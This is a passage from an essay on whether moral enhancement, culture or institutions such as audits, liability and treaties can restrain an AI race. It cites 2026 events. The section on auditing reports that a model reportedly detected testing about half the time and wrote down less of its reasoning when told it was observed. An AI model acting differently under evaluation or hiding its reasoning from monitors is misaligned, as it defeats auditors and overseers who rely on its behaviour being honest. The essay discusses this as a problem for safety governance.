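This explains well how people could come to endorse impartiality without having evolved to feel it, but it is less clear that they would act on it. Singer thinks people dislike inconsistency, which gives them some motive to change, but he recognises that selfish desires often prove stronger. The timing also needs explaining, since philosophers had been reasoning about ethics for more than two thousand years before most of the progress that Buchanan and Powell describe. Buchanan and Powell suggest that reasoning changed society only once people had enough security, literacy and freedom to discuss its conclusions.

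Buchanan, introducing his later book *Our Moral Fate*, identifies tribalism as another obstacle because it involves treating outsiders as incapable of reasoning. People who think of a rival nation this way will not feel they owe it any justification, so the process Singer describes may never begin.

Shannon Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) focuses more on character than on argument. Vallor thinks the effects of new technologies are now too hard to predict for any fixed set of rules to be adequate, so people need dispositions that will serve them in unfamiliar situations. She draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to describe twelve "technomoral" virtues, including honesty, humility, courage and care. The virtue most relevant to group rivalry is civility, which she defines as a willingness to deliberate and act with others, including distant strangers, on shared problems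 created by technology.

Vallor thinks people acquire these virtues through long practice, much as they acquire other skills. This practice includes learning to extend moral concern to the right people and in the right degree, so her ideal is not strict impartiality. Her approach is promising for AI because a humble or courageous person in one of the few positions that matter most could do a lot of good. But her book is a philosophical account of which virtues to cultivate. Only trials of methods such as school programmes, contact between groups and meditation can show how reliably people can cultivate them.

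### The abolition of slavery

British abolition is Buchanan and Powell's best example of deliberate cultural change. Campaigners formed a national committee in 1787. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire, although many of the people it freed had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. The main legal changes took about half a century, far less than the 2,500 years over which Persson and Savulescu see little moral improvement.

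To counter the claim that Africans were not rational enough to have rights, the campaigners arranged speaking tours and publications in which formerly enslaved people showed otherwise. They sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions there, and distributed copies of the drawings widely. They also gave clergymen ready-made sermons, because congregations trusted the clergy. Printing and a recent rise in literacy helped the campaign reach a large public. Buchanan and Powell add that Britain was richer and physically safer than ever before, and had a government that responded to public opinion.

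The threat theory fits some of this history better than the rest. The campaign lost ground in the 1790s, when the French Revolution made reform of any kind look dangerous, much as the theory would predict. But Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, during a long war with France. The abolitionists had prepared the way a year earlier by appealing to national rivalry, winning a partial ban that they presented as a way to weaken enemy colonies.

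Historians also disagree about how much Britain gave up. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), argued that the Caribbean colonies had become less valuable and that British industry no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still profitable when Parliament acted against it, and his evidence makes it hard to explain abolition by economic interest alone. Money still helped abolition pass, because the government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation. It paid the people they had enslaved nothing.

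Force also helped end slavery. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue defeated the French and founded Haiti, and a large revolt in Jamaica shortly before the 1833 act helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. The British navy seized slave ships for decades. In the United States, slavery ended only with a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. A supporter of moral bioenhancement could argue that a treatment that made slaveholders see enslaved people as equals would have been far less bloody, but it is hard to see why slaveholders would have taken it.

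Britain's abolition of the slave trade is still encouraging for anyone who wants states to limit AI, because its opponents also argued that rivals would take over whatever Britain gave up. Britain abolished the trade anyway, then spent years using treaties and its navy to get other countries to follow. But Britain could take that risk because losing a profitable trade to France would not have threatened its survival, whereas a government that expects advanced AI to determine who holds military power may think it has far more to lose.

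### The medieval Church and trust in strangers

The abolitionists set out to change people's minds. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, a 2019 study by Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, examines a much slower change that may have been largely unintended. They argue that the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church weakened Europe's extended families, which made Europeans more individualistic and more trusting of strangers.

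In Harvard Gazette's *Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties* (2019), Schulz says there is good evidence that European kinship once resembled kinship elsewhere. From late antiquity, the Church began prohibiting marriages that tied families together, and early in the second millennium it extended the ban to sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy and arranged marriage, and often required newly married couples to set up their own households. By 1500, and centuries earlier in some regions, small independent families had replaced clans in much of Europe. Schulz and colleagues think that people raised in clans learn to value obedience and loyalty to the group, while those without a clan have to learn to deal with strangers.

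To test this, the researchers calculated how long each country's population had lived under the medieval Church. They adjusted for migration after 1500, so Americans, for example, were assigned the exposure of their ancestors' countries. They measured the strength of kinship by rates of cousin marriage and by an index that included polygamy, clans and shared households. They then compared these figures with 24 psychological measures from surveys, experiments and observed behaviour. One measure was the number of unpaid parking tickets that United Nations diplomats accumulated in New York while they had immunity from the fines. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) reports that diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get tickets and less likely to pay them.

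Across countries, the correlation between exposure to the Western Church and a combined scale of individualism and fairness to strangers was 0.63, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. With geography held constant, another 500 years of exposure was associated with a difference of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations on four of the measures. One of these compared people's trust in foreigners, strangers and members of other religions with their trust in family, friends and neighbours. These differences are large, but they amount to only about 0.16 to 0.23 standard deviations per century. Abolition shows that culture can change faster than this comparison between countries suggests, but a similar process seems unlikely to help with AI in time.

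Schulz and colleagues say that they cannot firmly establish causation without a decisive natural experiment, but comparisons within countries strengthen their case. Within European countries, people in regions with longer exposure to the Western Church showed more trust and fairness towards strangers. Adult children of immigrants also showed more of both than others living in the same country if their parents came from places with longer exposure or weaker kinship. This makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to present-day laws or wealth, and it suggests that families pass such attitudes on. Exposure to the Eastern Church, which had laxer marriage rules, showed a much weaker association. The main results also generally survived controls for religion, disease and the similarity of neighbouring countries, though the researchers say that one environmental control, the potential for irrigation,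 needs separate discussion.

Even if the explanation is right, people can trust strangers without caring about them equally. Western Europeans had unusually weak kin ties by 1500, and over the following centuries they conquered much of the world and ran the Atlantic slave trade. Schulz and colleagues also describe an increase in individualism, so weaker loyalty to relatives need not make people less self-focused. Jonathan Beauchamp, a co-author, denies that weaker kinship is better, and notes in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* that close families provide a financial safety net.

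### Could culture be enough?

Supporters of biomedical enhancement can accept that morality is flexible and still doubt that culture will change it enough. Early humans gained from trading and marrying outside the group, which may have selected for a basic tolerance of outsiders. But nothing in their lives rewarded cooperation among billions of people to prevent a disaster that had never happened. Culture's successes have also been incomplete. Some forms of slavery persist, and factory farming is still common despite a long campaign for animal welfare.

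Buchanan and Powell reply that uneven progress is to be expected, because the development is recent and depends on rare conditions. They add that the rule of law, democracy, markets and human rights have already reduced some of the harm caused by group bias, whereas no biomedical treatment of the kind Persson and Savulescu want has solved any serious social problem. A global enhancement programme would also need international agreement, public consent and some way of dealing with countries that refused. If culture could achieve all that, it would be more capable than advocates of biomedical enhancement suppose.

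That last point counters the view that culture is nearly powerless, but Persson and Savulescu had moved away from that view by 2017. A more serious problem for Buchanan and Powell is that their methods have to work almost everywhere. Buchanan and Powell rely partly on the finding that developed democracies almost never fight each other. This offers little reassurance about AI, because China, the main rival of the United States, is not a democracy, and deliberate attempts to spread democracy have sometimes failed and done enormous harm. Their approach also works by changing whole populations, so it would do little about the rare person who wants to use AI to kill.

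These weaknesses are the best argument for combining the two approaches. Education and culture would give people better moral beliefs and safer surroundings, and biomedical treatment might help those who still could not act on their beliefs. A person ashamed of a racial aversion, as in Douglas's example, might need both. Buchanan and Powell do not object in principle, and call biomedical intervention one possible instrument among several. They disagree with Persson and Savulescu mainly about priorities, since they expect it to play at most a minor part. They also admit that the cultural changes they want may come too late to prevent a catastrophe. That is a good reason to study biomedical methods as well, but until researchers find one that works, a combined programme would have to rely on education and culture.

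## The case for institutions that do not require better people

Drugs and education are ways of trying to change what people want. Many political thinkers have preferred to leave motives alone and change what people gain or lose by acting on them. A factory owner who cares nothing for the town downstream will still filter his waste if dumping it costs him more than filtering it. If AI developers and governments respond to incentives the same way, humanity could make AI safer without first making people kinder.

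### Rules for people as they are

The philosopher David Hume gave this view its classic form in his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He endorses the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only his private interest, and should arrange the government so that this interest leads him to serve the public. Otherwise citizens have to trust the goodwill of their rulers, which Hume thought was no security at all.

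Hume admitted that the maxim was "false in fact", since most people are more honest than it assumes. But he thought people behaved worse in politics than in private life, because they would go further for a party than for themselves. Fear of disgrace restrains people less when they serve a party, because they can count on its approval and soon stop caring what opponents think.

Hume also described a case in which selfishness held group loyalty in check. The House of Commons controlled the government's money and could have taken over the Crown's other powers one by one. Hume thought it held back because the Crown had many offices to hand out, so most members would have lost personally if the House had stripped the Crown of its power. A modern equivalent might be a large reward for any employee of an AI company who reports that colleagues are hiding a danger. Hume's opponents called the Crown's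 influence corruption, and rewards for informers can tempt people to exaggerate.

James Madison, in *Federalist 51*, applied similar reasoning to the draft American constitution in 1788. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. He wanted to divide power among several offices and give each holder the means and a personal motive to resist the others. A senator who guards the Senate's powers out of vanity then protects the public about as well as one who does it on principle. Madison also expected a large republic to contain so many competing interests that no faction could easily gather a majority to oppress the rest.

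Hume and Madison were writing about institutions within a single country, where courts and police can enforce the rules. No such authority governs both the United States and China. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work is more useful here because she studied people who restrained one another with little help from a state. Simple economic models predicted that farmers sharing a canal or fishers sharing a bay would ruin it, since each gains by taking more. Ostrom and her colleagues went through hundreds of case studies and found that 18 of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers performed well. Of 44 groups of fishers, 33 had made informal rules about who could fish where and how.

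The rules varied so much that Ostrom gave up looking for the best ones, but the systems that lasted had broad features in common. It was clear who could use the resource, and the users helped to make the rules. They monitored one another or appointed monitors who answered to them. They punished a first offence lightly and repeated offences more severely. None of the groups relied on a threat that game theorists often assume, which is to stop cooperating forever after one violation.

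Laboratory experiments gave similar results. Eight participants could each invest tokens privately or in a shared resource that became less productive as people put more into it. The group would have earned most by investing 36 tokens in the resource. Purely self-interested players would have invested 64, and real participants invested even more. Letting them talk face to face raised their earnings considerably, although nothing enforced their promises. When experimenters only gave players the power to fine each other, the players used it so much that the cost outweighed the benefit. But groups that could talk and chose to adopt their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the maximum, even after fines.

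This is good evidence that people can govern themselves without being unusually virtuous, but it applies only partly to AI. Villagers know their neighbours and can see their boats. If they overfish one year, they can usually fish less the next, but a race to build advanced AI might not allow a second attempt.

Ostrom's findings also make Hume's maxim look less safe than he thought, because the participants kept many promises that knaves would have broken. Rules written for knaves can weaken such decency. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) examined day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw it as a service they were paying for, and it stayed high after the fines ended. An AI company might likewise treat a small fine as a business expense.

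### How a penalty changes a race

Suppose that two AI developers care only about their own results. Each can build its next system cautiously, with thorough testing, or rush it. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. The developers are in identical positions, so the table shows only one developer's results.

| Developer's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 6 | 0 |
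| Speed, with no penalty | 8 | 3 |
| Speed, with a fine of 5 and an 80 percent chance of detection | 4 | −1 |

With no penalty, a developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival is cautious, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. Both developers therefore rush and get 3 each, although they would each get 6 if both were cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Romano and colleagues used in their experiment, with different numbers.

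Now suppose that inspectors catch a rushing developer 80 percent of the time and fine it 5. The average fine for rushing is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so a developer that rushes now gets an average of 4 if its rival is cautious and −1 if its rival rushes. Caution is now the better choice in both cases, even though the developers are as selfish as before. If both are cautious, each gets 6 and neither pays a fine.

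The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If inspectors catch less than 40 percent of violations, the average fine is below 2 and developers still do better by rushing. If they catch more than 60 percent, the average fine is above 3 and caution is always better. Between those figures, each developer does best by copying the other, so they may both be cautious or both rush, depending on what each expects the other to do.

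Better motives could also solve the problem. Each developer would choose caution without any fine if γ, the weight it gives to an outsider's payoff, were above 0.6. That is a lot to expect of commercial competitors, and even more to expect of hostile states.

Hostility between developers, which models of technology races represent as enmity, makes the institution's job harder. If each developer gave the other's payoff a weight of −0.5, so that it enjoyed seeing the rival lose, the average fine would have to exceed 5.5 to guarantee caution. A fine of 5 would then be too small even if inspectors caught every violation. Good institutions reduce the need for better people, but they don't make motives irrelevant, because a penalty big enough for selfish rivals may be too small for rivals who hate each other.

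### Liability and independent audit

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, which gives even greedy shareholders a reason to want safe products. It requires courts that can trace the damage to the company, and a company that can afford to pay. It fails for very large disasters. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and even in a disaster that people survive, the company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion.

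The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk, and companies would have to carry insurance. This would make companies pay for dangerous behaviour before a catastrophe happened, but only if smaller accidents came first.

An audit can find a danger before it does any harm if auditors gain more from being accurate than from pleasing the company. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central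 fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment supports the institutional view unusually directly because the researchers changed the auditors' incentives without trying to find more honest auditors.

AI auditors face a problem that pollution inspectors don't, because an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Even an honest, well-paid auditor could approve a dangerous system of this kind.

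### Agreements between rivals

A verified agreement can create the penalty in the table without a world government. Each side accepts limits if the other does too, and complies because it expects the other to notice cheating and respond. National loyalty can even help, since a patriot who wants to hold back a foreign rival has reason to demand inspections there and may have to accept inspections at home in exchange.

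An agreement has to cover things that inspectors can find and count. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed an entire class of missiles under a 1987 treaty that let each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining.

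AI would probably be harder to monitor than missiles but easier than biological weapons. Training the most capable systems takes huge data centres and specialised chips, which inspectors could look for. But a finished model is a file that people can copy, and better algorithms may reduce the amount of computing a developer needs. Governments would also worry that inspectors were spies.

A conditional commitment binds nobody until enough others have joined. Signing early is fairly safe because no one has to slow down alone. This suits the range between the two detection rates above, where each developer would be cautious if it expected the other to be. It is hard to decide how many parties are enough. If the number is too low, dangerous rivals stay outside, and if it is too high, one holdout can block everyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but can't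 take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. A conditional commitment also needs continuing verification, or members will be tempted to cheat once it takes effect.

Rivals could also make caution the best choice without a fine by merging their projects or sharing the proceeds. If the two developers in the table split their combined payoff equally, each would get 6 when both were cautious. One that rushed against a cautious partner would get only 4, half of 8 + 0. If one partner rushed, the other would still do better by being cautious, because it would get 4 instead of 3.

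In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a similar promise to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI alone would judge whether another project met the conditions. For two states to merge their projects, each would have to believe that the other had no secret one. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

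Even a successful merger would be risky, because a single project would have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and the people in charge might gain the unchecked power that Madison wanted to prevent. Companies also have to consider competition law, which restricts cooperation between rivals. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offers advice on reducing the antitrust risk.

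### Citizens' assemblies and bodies for future people

A citizens' assembly works mainly by removing self-interest from a decision. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, as courts choose jurors, and give them time to hear experts and discuss what they hear. Members have no election to win and no donors to please, and companies can't cultivate them years in advance.

An assembly depends on organisers who choose experts fairly and on a government that will act on the assembly's advice. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for years. In a 2018 referendum, 66 percent of voters agreed. In France, an assembly of 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass their work on without a filter, but his government dropped or weakened many of them.

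An assembly on AI might still be partial to its own country. Romano and colleagues found that ordinary people tend to favour their compatriots, so members might sincerely conclude that their country should win the race. An assembly drawn from many countries would avoid some of this bias, but no government would have to obey it.

John and MacAskill (2021), in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose bodies to represent future people, whom governments tend to neglect because they can't vote. They would start with research institutes inside government and assessments of how new policies affect future generations. They also propose an assembly chosen by lot and a legislative house, both with a mandate to defend future generations. Such bodies give some living people a professional interest in the distant future, because officials can earn a reputation by representing future people well. But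 future people can't dismiss a lazy representative, and it may take decades to find out whether a representative's warnings were right.

Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, under a 2015 law. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, which they should follow unless they have a good reason not to, but cannot veto anything. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, but the first minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear how much Howe contributed. An AI commissioner with these powers could warn the public about a dangerous project but could not stop it.

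More powerful offices may not survive for long. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations that could demand information and ask for time to examine bills. Parliament let the commission lapse after one term.

### What governments and companies have tried

By early December 2026, most attempts to restrain AI development relied on goodwill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but no outsider could hold it to that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had removed the pledge in February. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the table, a developer that is cautious alone gets 0, which may explain why such promises are fragile.

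OpenAI had given itself a similar exception. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 the company changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Unlike the commitments described above, these conditional policies release a company from its promise when a rival behaves badly but don't bind it to anything new when a rival behaves well.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Signing committed them to nothing, so the statement too relies on goodwill,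 but enforcement would need the tools they asked for. One signatory, John Schulman, added that the statement helps to create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. That is useful for conditional commitments, because people are more likely to propose them if they know that others would consider joining.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Both pledges rely on goodwill, and neither company can punish the other for breaking its promise. Still, Altman's quick response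 suggests that a public commitment can put useful pressure on a rival.

In a second essay, Amodei describes another source of pressure. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is close to what Hume had in mind, because even a company that cares only about hiring talented staff has a reason to behave better. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the tactic but thinks that Anthropic also induces its competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own standards are badly inadequate. Amodei's second essay also sets out minimum principles for legislation and opposes a broad federal law that would override state rules.

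Illinois already has one of those state rules, a law requiring audits of AI developers. Unlike the companies' pledges, it relies on enforcement. It can't bind a foreign government, and the Gujarat experiment suggests its value will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

The federal government has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agrees to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

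On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for these steps. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditors and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The companies also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. Deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the accord still relies on goodwill. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced false readings in Gujarat. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* says the signatories acknowledged that governments might later write these measures into law, which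 could make them binding.

The United States and China have also agreed to talk about advanced AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the first dialogue would take place by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and creating a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

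Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The agreement relies on goodwill and would be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. A channel for the two governments to discuss incidents would be easier to use and could stop one from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

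None of this has slowed the race between the United States and China. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the agreement will not affect their competition, and that American companies need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States is also tightening limits on China's access to advanced chips. Those limits rely on enforcement, but they restrain only China.

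### Who would want such institutions?

If people are too selfish and partial to handle AI safely, they may also be too selfish and partial to create the institutions that would restrain them. Leaders have to negotiate a treaty, for example, and voters have to tolerate it. Persson and Savulescu's doubts about whether voters would accept sacrifices apply here too.

The usual reply is that self-interested parties often accept limits that also bind their rivals. In the table, a fine that applies to both developers raises each one's payoff from 3 to 6, so each can support the rule without caring about the other. Madison argued that even the strong will accept a government that protects the weak, because they are unsure how long their strength will last. An AI company that may fall behind next year has the same reason to accept rules now.

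The protection of the ozone layer is a global example of this. Scientists warned in the 1970s that CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years but backed international limits in 1986. It expected stricter American rules that its foreign competitors would otherwise escape, and it hoped to sell substitutes.

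Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the following year. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. A fund created in 1990 helped poorer countries with the costs. The treaty did not depend on DuPont's directors becoming less selfish. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the chemicals fell by about 99 percent.

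But the ozone problem was much easier than AI. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. Companies could also develop substitutes that did nearly the same job. A government that wants AI for military superiority has no harmless substitute that is equally powerful.

Leaders may also disagree with the numbers in the table. "But whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters in November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. A government that thought it would probably win, and that saw little danger in rushing, might put the value of a race at 7 instead of 3. It would then be worse off accepting a rule that gave both sides 6, even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly. More altruism wouldn't necessarily change its mind, since it might think its victory would be good for everyone. It would first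 have to be persuaded that the race was more dangerous than it believed.

At Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788, even Madison called it "a chimerical idea" that any form of government could secure liberty without some virtue in the people. He thought they needed at least enough virtue and intelligence to choose good representatives. An AI treaty would similarly need voters, perhaps helped by some screening of candidates for high office, to choose leaders who kept to it when cheating looked advantageous. It would also need inspectors who reported what they found.

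## The case for better reasoning, through human enhancement or AI advice

Madison wanted voters to have both intelligence and virtue, and some philosophers think intelligence is scarcer. In their view, most people already want to avoid a catastrophe and treat others decently, but they misjudge facts, risks and one another. The remedy would be to help people think better, by improving their brains or giving them AI systems to reason with.

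### Harris on prejudice and stupidity

John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argues that the only reliable ways to make people morally better are to improve their general ability to think and to use old methods such as upbringing and education. His main example is racism. Douglas had treated an aversion to people of another race as a feeling that a drug might weaken. Harris doubts that it is much like a fear of spiders, because racists usually hold false beliefs about the people they dislike or generalise recklessly from a few cases. Evidence and logic can correct both mistakes, he argues, and education, public disapproval and legislation have greatly reduced racism over the past century without drugs. He also worries that a drug to weaken a racist's aversion might weaken the aversion people ought to feel towards a torturer.

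Douglas replied in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that an emotion can depend on a belief and still respond to direct treatment. For instance, a sedative can calm a nervous flyer without changing his belief about how often planes crash.

Tajfel's experiments also count against Harris's account of prejudice. The Bristol boys had no false beliefs about people who underestimate dots, yet they favoured their own group. Harris could answer that the boys expected fellow members to favour them in return, which would fit the pattern Balliet and colleagues found. That expectation is a belief, and evidence might change it.

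Harris is more convincing when he argues that incompetence and negligence are at least as likely as malice to cause a disaster. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that "in a global village there will be global village idiots". The argument applies well to AI, because a kind engineer who misunderstood a dangerous system might release it as readily as a selfish engineer would. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is a danger, and say they focused on wickedness because they were making a case for moral enhancement.

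But better reasoning does little for people who already know what is right and fail to do it, and Harris himself says we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should. Persson and Savulescu think, for example, that no improvement in reasoning could match the effect of drugs that reduce the sex drive of paedophiles. They also suspect that anti-racism is often a façade that can give way when resources become scarce, and cite the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

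The two sides later moved somewhat closer. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) wrote that effective moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) noted that Persson and Savulescu now distinguished improving people's morality from merely increasing their motivation to be moral.

In the laboratory study *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) grouped participants by intelligence or personality and had them repeatedly play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The more intelligent groups ended up cooperating much more, especially in games where cheating brought an immediate gain but a later loss. More agreeable groups also cooperated more, but only for a while. This rough comparison between intelligence and good nature supports Harris,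 though only for situations in which people meet repeatedly and have time to learn. Intelligence might help much less in a race that one side could win outright, since the loser could not retaliate.

Ahlskog (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, recommends combining better thinking with weaker self-interest. In his model, people divide their limited time or money among themselves, their friends and family, and everyone else, according to how much they care about each. To take an invented example, suppose someone gives these groups weights of 5, 3 and 2 and divides ten hours in proportion, so everyone else gets two hours. If a drug doubles the weight on friends and family to 6, everyone else gets only about an hour and a half, although he cares about them as much as before. If the drug instead cuts his self-interest from 5 to 3, friends and family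 get 3.75 hours and everyone else gets 2.5.

Ahlskog thinks weakening self-interest is safer than strengthening empathy, which tends to favour people close to us. He partly agrees with writers who would rather improve reasoning and self-control, because these regulate feelings such as empathy. He aims to solve collective action problems, including arms races, and says his proposals would not deal with the few people who are malicious.

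### Which enhancement has to come first?

Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that scientists have to discover a moral enhancer before anyone can use it. Persson and Savulescu admit that this will take a lot of research. Cleverer scientists would presumably finish it sooner, so cognitive enhancement may have to come first. Slowing science until people's morals improved would also slow research on moral enhancement.

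Persson and Savulescu defended caution by comparing scientific progress to a lottery. They thought that accepting a 1 percent chance of losing everything for a 2 percent chance of a small gain would be almost crazy, and that more science could add only a little to lives that were already good. Fenton answers that this is true only of fortunate people, and that someone with an incurable disease or failing crops could gain a great deal from further science. She adds that refusing enhancement does not guarantee survival, because humanity may need cleverer scientists to deal with a threat such as climate change.

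Persson and Savulescu do not want to pause cognitive enhancement. Their main reply is that greater intelligence also makes malicious people more dangerous, since a brilliant biologist who wanted to kill millions would be a greater threat than a mediocre one. Harris thinks enhanced scientists might produce a vaccine in time. Persson and Savulescu doubted this in 2011, citing an experimental Ebola vaccine that worked in monkeys but had to be given within 30 minutes of exposure.

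Both sides can claim some support from what happened next. Science did find a defence against the deadliest species of Ebola virus, and regulators approved an effective vaccine in 2019. But it came too late for the more than 11,000 people who had already died in an epidemic in West Africa.

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose a way out of the dilemma. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would receive cognitive enhancers, after psychological screening for very dangerous traits. Once they found a safe and effective moral enhancer, anyone could choose to take it, but only people who did could also have the cognitive enhancers. Someone who wanted a better memory for his career would then have a selfish reason to become a better person. Gordon and Ragonese concede that the screening could miss someone and that the enhancers could leak to the public,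 but they think doing without moral enhancement would be riskier.

AI makes this plan harder to carry out. The plan depends on controlling access to cognitive enhancers, and capable AI systems already give ordinary users some of the help such a drug would provide. An AI company could try to screen customers before giving them its most powerful systems, but anyone can copy an openly released model. AI may also be the fastest way to speed up research, so scientists might depend on it to find a moral enhancer, even though AI is what made finding one urgent.

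### Smarter people before smarter machines

A more ambitious proposal is to make people more intelligent before anyone builds superhuman AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international halt to work on superhuman AI and suggest using some of the extra time to enhance human intelligence. Other advocates, including the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, have looked into ways to do this, mainly by selecting embryos or editing their genes.

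Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI reliably pursue what its makers intended, and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but here they would have to see in advance that a plausible plan was going to fail. Yudkowsky hopes that people much smarter than today's best researchers could do this, above all by noticing when their own ideas were unsound.

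He puts less of the blame on motives than Persson and Savulescu do. If he is right, perfectly impartial developers could still build something they didn't understand and die along with everyone else. But they would probably find it easier to agree on a halt, so better motives would still be useful.

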